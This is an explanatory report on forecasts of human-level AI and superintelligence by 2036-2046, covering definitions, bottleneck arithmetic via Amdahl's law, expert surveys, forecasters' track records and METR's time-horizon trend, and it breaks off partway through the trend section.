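# Will machine cognition far exceed human cognition within 10 to 20 years, and which bottlenecks would that remove?

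## What would it mean for machines to think far better than people?

Superintelligence is the usual name for a machine system that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built one. Researchers disagree about whether someone will within 10 to 20 years (by about 2036 to 2046), or whether AI will improve only modestly over the next decade. They also disagree about which limits on scientific and technological progress such a system would remove, and which would remain however well machines think.

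These disagreements are connected. In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) called human brain power arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. If he is right, machines that think far better than people would speed up nearly everything, so it matters a great deal whether they arrive in 2030 or 2060. If progress is limited mostly by experiments, factories and permits, their arrival would change less. Which limits they would remove also depends on what "far better" means, because a machine that thinks like a person, only faster, would not remove the same obstacles as one that has ideas no person could have.

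### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI means AI that does nearly all cognitive work as well as a skilled person. Many people use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for roughly the same thing, but their definitions differ. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Wikipedia's definition requires AI to match people across virtually all cognitive tasks. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, discussed the commentator Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 met at least OpenAI's definition. Cotra thought the model met neither definition, partly because it could not yet run a vending machine profitably.

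Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, trace the idea of superintelligence to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Bostrom's definition in *Superintelligence* (2014) is somewhat less demanding. It requires a system to greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and the word "virtually" lets a system count even if it is hopeless at some odd task.

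Most definitions don't specify how much better "greatly" means. But the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from a small research group called the AI Futures Project, defines a superintelligence as having a lead over the best humans twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional.

### Speed, copies and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, summarises the three ways he describes in which a machine could exceed people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves when someone adds members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do tasks that other animals cannot.

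The gains from running an AI system faster and from running more copies of it multiply together, but only for some kinds of work. Suppose a system matches a good human researcher, works 10 times as fast, and is cheap enough for its owner to run 1,000 copies. Together, the copies do 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 researcher-years of thinking each calendar year. They can check 10,000 unrelated conjectures in a year if each would take one person a year to check.

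Some problems have to be solved in sequence. A proof might have 20 steps, each of which would take a person a year and depend on the answer to the step before. A thousand copies of a human-level machine running at human speed would take about 20 years, as long as one person. One copy running at ten times human speed would take two years, and the other 999 would add almost nothing. If the proof needed an idea that no human-level mind would reach, more copies or more speed wouldn't help much, and the machine would need a higher quality of thinking.

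The reading guide makes the same point with an everyday example. One person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one person would. Its author infers from this that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable crowd at anything the crowd can do. Crowds seem to have one advantage, their diversity of knowledge and approaches, though a fast system could try varied approaches one after another.

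Machines have some advantage on both counts. Bostrom points out that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, and that a new copy of a machine mind starts with everything its predecessors knew, whereas a human scientist needs decades of schooling. But the million-fold figure describes components. It is weak evidence of how fast a whole system would think through a problem, so it doesn't belong in the calculation above.

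Human-level AI might become superintelligent in the collective or speed sense as soon as its owner has enough hardware. Bostrom also argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same even though they start out good at different things.

### Milestones, and why their dates differ

Forecasters usually divide progress toward superintelligence into milestones rather than predicting only when it will arrive. Three of the milestones below (the Automated Coder, the SAR and the TED-AI) come from the AI Futures Project.

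| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
| Human-level AI | AI does nearly all cognitive work as well as a skilled person |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
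| Superintelligence | AI far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all cognitive work |

This order is plausible but not guaranteed. A SAR only has to be good at AI research, which takes coding and what forecasters call research taste. Research taste is judgement about which directions to pursue, which experiments to run and what to learn from them. A TED-AI also has to beat the best lawyers, diagnosticians and negotiators. Human-level AI could arrive before a SAR if research taste turned out to be unusually hard for machines.

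*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) shows that the dates for different milestones can be far apart, even when one group forecasts them from the same evidence. In November 2026, every forecaster in the group expected a SAR to arrive in 2027, but their probabilities for a TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. The gap can be much wider further up the table. In the group's December 2025 forecasts, Eli Lifland gave a 60% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years, and a 40% chance that it would take longer or never happen.

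So a headline that gives a date for "AI" may refer to a coding system, with superintelligence still years away. The word "timelines" is even less precise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows these forecasts in his newsletter thezvi, notes that people use it for the time until some capability exists, until it affects the physical world, or until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The physical effects matter most for science and technology, and they may come well after the capability.

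### Uneven ability, and whether intelligence has one scale

AI systems progress less evenly than the table suggests. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told NDTV in October 2026 that AI capabilities are "spiky". He said the systems are in many ways already superintelligent in mathematics but still fall short on parts of common sense. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the same systems also do far worse on messy work inside companies than their scores on tidy benchmarks suggest.

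Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this pattern "strange intelligence". They warn that a system may have outstanding general ability even if it makes silly mistakes that few humans would make, and may lack that ability even if it excels on one kind of test, such as an IQ test. They also agree with the philosopher Susan Schneider that AI need not pass through a humanlike stage as it improves. It may be far ahead of people on some tasks and far behind on others throughout its development.

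Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, thinks this unevenness invalidates the whole idea. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He sees no evidence that a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus can be ranked by intelligence. A squirrel, for example, can remember where several thousand acorns are, which no person can. Kelly also argues from engineering that every design involves trade-offs, so one general-purpose mind cannot outperform specialised ones at everything. He observes that after two centuries of industry, no single machine beats an average human at every physical task.

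The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Kelly in the 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that a machine could exceed people on all the relevant dimensions at once, which would make it smarter even by Kelly's standard. He also thinks the argument does not require a machine to exceed people on every dimension. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees, but that does not help the chimpanzees.

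Russell's argument is stronger than Chilson and Schwitzgebel's. They are right that any single score for intelligence depends on arbitrary weights. One reasonable formula gives a system 3.56, and an equally reasonable one gives it a quite different score. But if system A beats system B on every task in the list, A scores higher under any choice of positive weights. "Better at every task" therefore requires a list of tasks and a comparison on each, but no common scale. "Better at nearly every task" also requires agreement that the exceptions are unimportant. The parrot and the dolphin remain unranked, but neither claim requires ranking them.

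Part of Kelly's objection still holds. The word "far" requires some measure of distance, and the AI Futures Project's "twice the gap" assumes a scale that Kelly would deny exists. The exceptions can also matter even if they are few, because a system that does nine parts of a research project brilliantly but cannot do the tenth has to wait for a person.

### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

A bottleneck is the input or step that limits the whole, so that improving anything else brings little. A formula that bears the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl makes the idea exact. If thinking takes up a share *s* of the time a project needs, and thinking becomes *k* times faster while everything else stays the same, then the whole project speeds up by

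1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

The term (1 − *s*) is the share of the time that faster thinking does not change, and *s*/*k* is the thinking time that remains. For example, thinking might become 100 times faster in a project that would otherwise take ten years.

| Share of thinking (*s*) | Time before | Time after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 years of thinking, 5 of other work | 5.05 years | about 2 times |
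| 0.9 | 9 years of thinking, 1 of other work | 1.09 years | about 9.2 times |

Even infinitely fast thinking would speed up the work only by a factor of 2 in the top row and 10 in the bottom row. Most of the disagreement about what superintelligence would do for science is therefore about *s*, which surely differs between pure mathematics and drug trials, for example. The bottleneck also moves. In the bottom row, thinking starts as nine-tenths of the work and ends as about a twelfth. From there, halving the one year of other work would nearly double the speed again, to about 17 times the original, while doubling the speed of thought would barely increase it.

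AI research may offer a rough example. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. With *k* = 12 and an overall speed-up of 1.9, Amdahl's formula gives a value slightly above one half for *s*, the share of the work that AI speeds up.

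That number is unreliable because people are poor judges of their own productivity, and because the 12 describes the newest model while the 1.9 covers about a year. METR itself saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. Still, the example shows why each worker can gain a lot while the whole gains only modestly.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the amount of other work stays fixed, which is often false because better thinking can replace some of that work. If better planning cut the experiments in the top row from five years to two, the project would take 2.05 years, making it almost five times as fast instead of twice as fast.

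Economists call two inputs substitutes when more of one can easily make up for less of the other, and complements when each needs the other. A calculation that predicts how a molecule behaves can substitute for a laboratory test. A particle physicist and a particle collider are complements. In Kelly's example, physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider.

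The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the mix of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by one percent and output stays the same. Above 1, the inputs are good substitutes, and more thinking can keep raising output even if nothing else grows. Below 1, they are complements, and output rises towards a ceiling set by the scarce input. At exactly 1, there is no ceiling, and each doubling of thinking raises output by the same fixed percentage. In Amdahl's formula, where the two inputs are the speed of thinking and the speed of other work, the elasticity is one half, so they are complements.

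Elasticity can also change as people adapt. In the AI Futures Project's model, automating more coding brings diminishing gains because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. But Lifland expected a company with vast amounts of AI labour to shift towards research that needs less computing power, and partly for that reason he adjusted his forecast towards slightly faster progress. It is unclear how far such adaptation can go.

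### How to read a forecast

Forecasts of these milestones usually come as a median date, a probability by a date, or a conditional forecast. A median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Readers can easily mistake it for a prediction that the event will happen that year, and the range around it can be very wide. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the full automation of coding was mid-2032, but he gave a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance only by 2085.

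Forecasters also revise their medians. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and that Lifland's shifted by a similar amount. A shift of a year or two is small for a range as wide as Lifland's, but frequent shifts are a reason not to treat any one median as settled.

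The probability of reaching a milestone by a given date is one point on a curve, and two points from the same forecast can leave opposite impressions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of what Anthropic calls powerful AI at around 6% by early 2027 and at more than half within 10 years. The 6% alone would make the author sound like a sceptic, but the same piece says society is massively underpreparing.

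A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027 assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so their forecast doesn't cover a world in which companies or governments hold development back. An unconditional forecast has to include both worlds, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a SAR by the end of 2027 a 60% chance without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown 30% likely. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. A slowdown is already being publicly debated. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind support and President Trump opposes.

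## What do forecasters expect by 2036 and 2046, and how good is their record?

Current forecasts of the chance of human-level AI by 2036 range from under 20% to well over 50%, depending on the forecaster and the definition. Far fewer people have published a probability for superintelligence, and most of those forecasts cover the next one to three years.

### Current forecasts

The largest survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has asked nearly the same questions since 2016. The group published its latest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the 1,580 respondents together gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

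The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

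Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. On 26 July 2026, its combined forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

Newer forecasts published in November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic, include those of the AI Futures Project and two guests of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a 10–20% chance that AI will set off runaway AI improvement within three years. His median forecast for full automation is 2040. Patel himself has argued that extreme superintelligence could come soon.

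| Forecaster | Answers from | Milestone | Condition | By 2036 | By 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Dec 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted | Under 50% | Over 50% (median 2042) |
| AI Impacts survey | Dec 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | Science continues undisrupted | Under 50% | Under 50% (median 2098) |
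| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Apr–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | None, after conversion | Under 20% | About 33% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | Same | None, after conversion | Under 40% | Just under 40% |
| Metaculus | Jul 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | None | Over 50% (median 2028) | Over 50% |
| Metaculus | Jul 2026 | "First general AI system" | None | Over 50% (median 2032) | Over 50% |
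| AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | TED-AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | At least 35–65% (its range for before 2028) | At least the same |
| Paul Christiano | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence | No slowdown | At least about 33% (his figure for one year) | At least the same |
| Ege Erdil | Nov 2026 | Full automation | None stated | Under 50% | Over 50% (median 2040) |

Many of these entries are only bounds. A median of 2042, for example, implies a probability of at most 50% by 2036 and at least 50% by 2046. Forecasts that stop at 2027 set a minimum for 2036, because the chance that something has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later.

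The institute's median of 2050 applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the experts gave an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 50% = 40%, so an expert with that median still thinks AGI by 2050 is less likely than not. Under the same condition, the experts gave 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, which become 20% and 60% overall. Linear interpolation between these three points gives about 33% by 2046 and 50% by around 2057. These figures are approximate because the calculation combines medians from separate questions as if one person had given them all.

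The newest survey does not fit in the table because it asked researchers to pick a date range rather than give a probability. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. In total, about two-thirds thought AGI was already here or expected it within five years. Even a random sample of 103 people could be off by nearly ten percentage points, and a small online poll is unlikely to be random.

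### Why the answers differ

Definitions explain part of the disagreement. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, and the later question is harder partly because it requires the system to assemble a model car by controlling a robot. Cybernews counted a system as AGI if it could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The Forecasting Research Institute used a much stricter definition. Its AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

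But definitions can't explain all of the difference. AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. That is harder than the institute's AGI, so it should come later. Yet AI Impacts' respondents gave it a median date of 2042, while the institute's experts didn't expect a 50% chance of the easier milestone until the 2050s. This is even more puzzling because AI Impacts' respondents answered 16 months earlier, when AI systems could do much less.

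One reason may be that people do not take survey definitions very literally. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines could do every task and others when machines could take over every occupation. The dates were 2042 and 2098, even though a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may have pictured a world in which people keep a few jobs, such as being priests, even though machines could do them better. That cannot explain much of the 56-year gap if respondents were really answering a question about what is feasible. Alternatively, they may not have thought very carefully about the questions.

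AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks and occupations into a single estimate. It finds that people cite the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations, which makes the survey seem to support earlier arrival more strongly than it does. In rounds such as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some researchers gave a probability for a fixed year, while others gave the year in which the probability would reach a fixed level. The fixed-year question tends to produce later dates.

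The forecasts of November 2026 assume different conditions from the rest. Christiano assumes, as do Lifland and colleagues, that nobody deliberately slows development, while Metaculus forecasters have to allow for a pause, a war or a new law.

The results also depend on who is surveyed. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 10% responded. Portfolio notes that the sample probably has too few people from frontier AI companies, which have been publishing less at those venues. People at these companies see unreleased systems first, but they also have financial reasons to believe in rapid progress, so including more of them might not make the median more accurate.

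*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic, explains that university researchers came to emphasise rigorous results over predictions because earlier promises gave the field a bad reputation during the "AI winters", periods when interest in AI collapsed. But the paper also says it is now hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently call out of reach for long. Some of them expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, yet go on living as before. A survey might count them as expecting human-level AI soon, even though the belief has little influence on what they do.

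Selection can also bias forecasts in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. The same problem is surely worse among the best-known individual forecasters, since people who expect AI to change everything soon are more likely to make a career of forecasting it.

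Even experts on the same panel disagree widely. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts gave a probability of at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation across all the panel's questions, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Because the median hides this disagreement, it would be wrong to say that "the experts" expect AGI in the 2050s.

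Some forecasters' answers go out of date faster than others'. Lifland's median for a SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027 in less than three months, mostly because of METR's study. The institute's panel changes its mind more slowly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel answered before METR published its study, so its next forecasts may well give earlier dates, but its past revisions give no reason to expect a shift of decades.

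The same experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be at least as large as agriculture's. By the arithmetic above, their median chance of AGI by then is only a little over 20%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a few very high answers can raise an average without changing the median. Still, some experts seem to expect enormous effects from AI that falls short of the institute's demanding definition of AGI.

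### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Most of these forecasts stop at human-level AI and don't estimate how long superintelligence would take after that. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of doing every task better and more cheaply, and a 60% chance that they would be within 30 years.

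The survey's respondents also estimated the chance that machine intelligence would dramatically speed up technological improvement worldwide, for example by a factor of ten. The median estimate was 80% within 30 years, higher than the 60% for vastly superhuman machines. So at least some respondents probably thought cheap and plentiful machines of roughly human ability would be enough to transform technology.

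An older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), found a similar gap in answers collected in 2012 and 2013. The experts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, and expected superintelligence to follow in less than 30 years.

The length of this gap can matter more than the date of human-level AI. AI Impacts' figure is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2042. If the cases that meet that date do so in about 2034 on average, 12 years remain until 2046. A straight line between a 10% chance of superintelligence after two years and 60% after 30 years gives about 28% after 12 years, so the chance of superintelligence by 2046 is roughly 0.5 × 28% = 14%. If superintelligence instead followed within two or three years, the chance by 2046 would be close to 50%. Citing the 2042 date as evidence for superintelligence within 20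 years therefore assumes a short gap, which the median respondent in 2022 didn't expect.

This calculation is rough because it combines answers from two different years, and few respondents would have checked their answers against each other. 80,000 Hours reports that the researchers also gave about a 50% chance of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, once AI can do all tasks. That is hard to reconcile with only 10% after two years, unless many of them imagine an explosion that takes considerably longer.

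The newer forecasters mostly expect a much shorter gap, because they think AI that can do AI research will quickly build better AI. Mowshowitz expects a SAR to lead quickly to a TED-AI or to superintelligence. The Cybernews poll suggests that many researchers are unconvinced. Only 5.9% said superintelligence already exists, while 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a technological breakthrough, compared with just over half for AGI. A breakthrough could come soon, particularly if AI helps to find it, but predicting when is much harder than extrapolating a trend.

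### Forecasts that came too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They still can't, four decades after his 1985 deadline, so even a leading expert was wrong by a wide margin.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told the VISION-21 symposium in March 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. No such system existed in 2023, but Vinge also said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that range has not yet ended. If superintelligence arrives in 2029, his thirty-year forecast will have been six years too early but his range will have been correct, which would be a very good result for a forecast made 36 years ahead. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026)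 describes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as holding a more qualified version of Vinge's expectation.

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites a more recent forecast that failed more quickly, Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. By most definitions, AI had not reached that level by then. As described earlier, Ajeya Cotra did not think in January 2026 that one of the best models available even qualified as AGI. The Gizmodo article also quotes Dario Amodei's prediction of systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, which could still come true.

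We can't calculate an error rate from any of this, because people remember Simon for being famous and badly wrong, and nobody has a full list of the cautious researchers of 1965 to compare him with. Better evidence comes from forecasters who gave probabilities in advance, on questions with clear answers.

### Forecasts that came too late

The Forecasting Research Institute held such a tournament in 2022, with 80 experts, 89 superforecasters and 172 questions. One question concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems achieved a gold-medal score in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts on AI had given it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

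If a forecaster's probabilities are reliable, events she rates at 2.3% should happen about one time in 43. One such event could be bad luck, but the institute's panel also underestimated AI at programming. It forecast a score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, and AI reached 33%.

When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3.1 hours, nearly reaching the year-end forecast in under three weeks.

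Forecasters who expect rapid progress have also underestimated it. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Project's model, the group's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In November Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's study that the factor was 1.7. METR's own range is wide, so the forecast may have been less wrong than it looks.

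All these errors are in the same direction, but they aren't independent, because they mostly reflect one development, the rapid improvement of language models at mathematics and programming since 2022. They also concern the tasks at which AI has improved fastest, where a computer can check many of the answers. A forecaster could underestimate all of these scores and still be right, or even too optimistic, about when AI will be able to negotiate a contract or manage a laboratory.

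### AI 2027, graded by its own authors

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its many intermediate predictions make it easier to grade than most forecasts.

The authors first judged that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. At 75%, 12 months of progress in the scenario takes 16 months in reality. By this standard the scenario was too fast, but it was much more accurate than critics who expected progress to stall.

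After METR's study, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The earlier grades are still valid, because they covered a range of predictions and the new figure covers only how much AI speeds up AI development. The new figure is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as it used to be, and it attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. At the low end of that range, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.24, and the five-month lead would probably disappear.

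The forecasters deserve credit for publishing their grades and changing their minds. But their forecast looked too fast for more than a year and then too slow on its most important measure, so a single good or bad year is weak evidence about the final date.

### What the record can tell us about 2046

Experts have repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores, but that doesn't establish that their dates for AGI should be ten or twenty years earlier, because nobody has measured the same error in forecasts of AGI itself. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, experts have no track record on AGI because it hasn't yet arrived by the definitions in these surveys. The only long-range forecasts old enough to check are ones like Simon's, and they would suggest moving the dates later.

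Revisions to the surveys are another possible guide. AI Impacts' date for machines that do every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Over those eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The date did not recede, contrary to the joke that human-level AI is always a few decades away. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a similar range of dates more than a decade ago, so someone who trusted them in 2013 would have had little reason to change her mind since.

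Still, we shouldn't expect the trend in these dates to continue. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, around the release of ChatGPT, and that release can't surprise people again. A consistent forecaster also shouldn't be able to predict which way her own forecast will move. If she is sure that she will give a 60% chance next year, she has the evidence to give 60% now. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) applies this principle to individual forecasters. They moved towards earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, mostly towards later ones in 2025, and towards earlier ones again in 2026, so extending the 2025 trend would have given the wrong direction for 2026.

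The record gives good reason to distrust extreme confidence. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, reports the latest panel's conclusion that few people had predicted today's AI even five years earlier. A forecast for 2046 covers four five-year periods. Anyone who gives superintelligence by then a 2% or 98% chance is claiming a precision that nobody has shown over even one such period.

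Between those extremes, the record does little to show whether 30% or 70% is the better estimate. It is somewhat more useful for comparing forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave the olympiad result almost four times the probability that superforecasters did, which is slight evidence that knowing the field helps. It would take many more such results to outweigh the superforecasters' better records on other subjects.

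The next two years will test the fast forecasts much better. Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of that somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028, unless development slows. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If 2029 begins without such a system and nobody has slowed development, that will be evidence for Erdil's view over Kokotajlo's, although Erdil's median of 2040 will still be more than a decade away.

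## Where do the measured trends lead if they continue?

If the best-known trend in AI ability, measured by METR, continues, then sometime between 2028 and 2031 AI systems will be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person a year. Many forecasts of fast AI progress depend on this trend. As Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. But a year-long software task is still human-level work, and progress at high reliability looks much slower in the research that AI companies actually do.

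### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and keeps a running record in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR first pays people to do the tasks and times them. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes people. If a task takes people *t* hours and the model's 50% horizon is *h* hours, the curve has the form

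*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*b*), which is the 80% horizon.

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. If we treat the 16 hours as exact, *b* is about 0.84. The same curve predicts 95% success only on tasks of about half an hour, and 99% success only on tasks of about four minutes. The four-minute figure is only a rough indication, because METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks to measure.

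The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, so the chance of success can vary widely among tasks of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third and failed every time on another third, so trying again would help only with the rest.

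### The trend so far

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range |

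The first four rows use estimates that METR (2026) published in January. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, lowering its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

Estimates of the doubling time depend on where the trend line starts. METR's January analysis gives 196 days from 2019 onwards, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Recent estimates from other groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute, cluster around four months.

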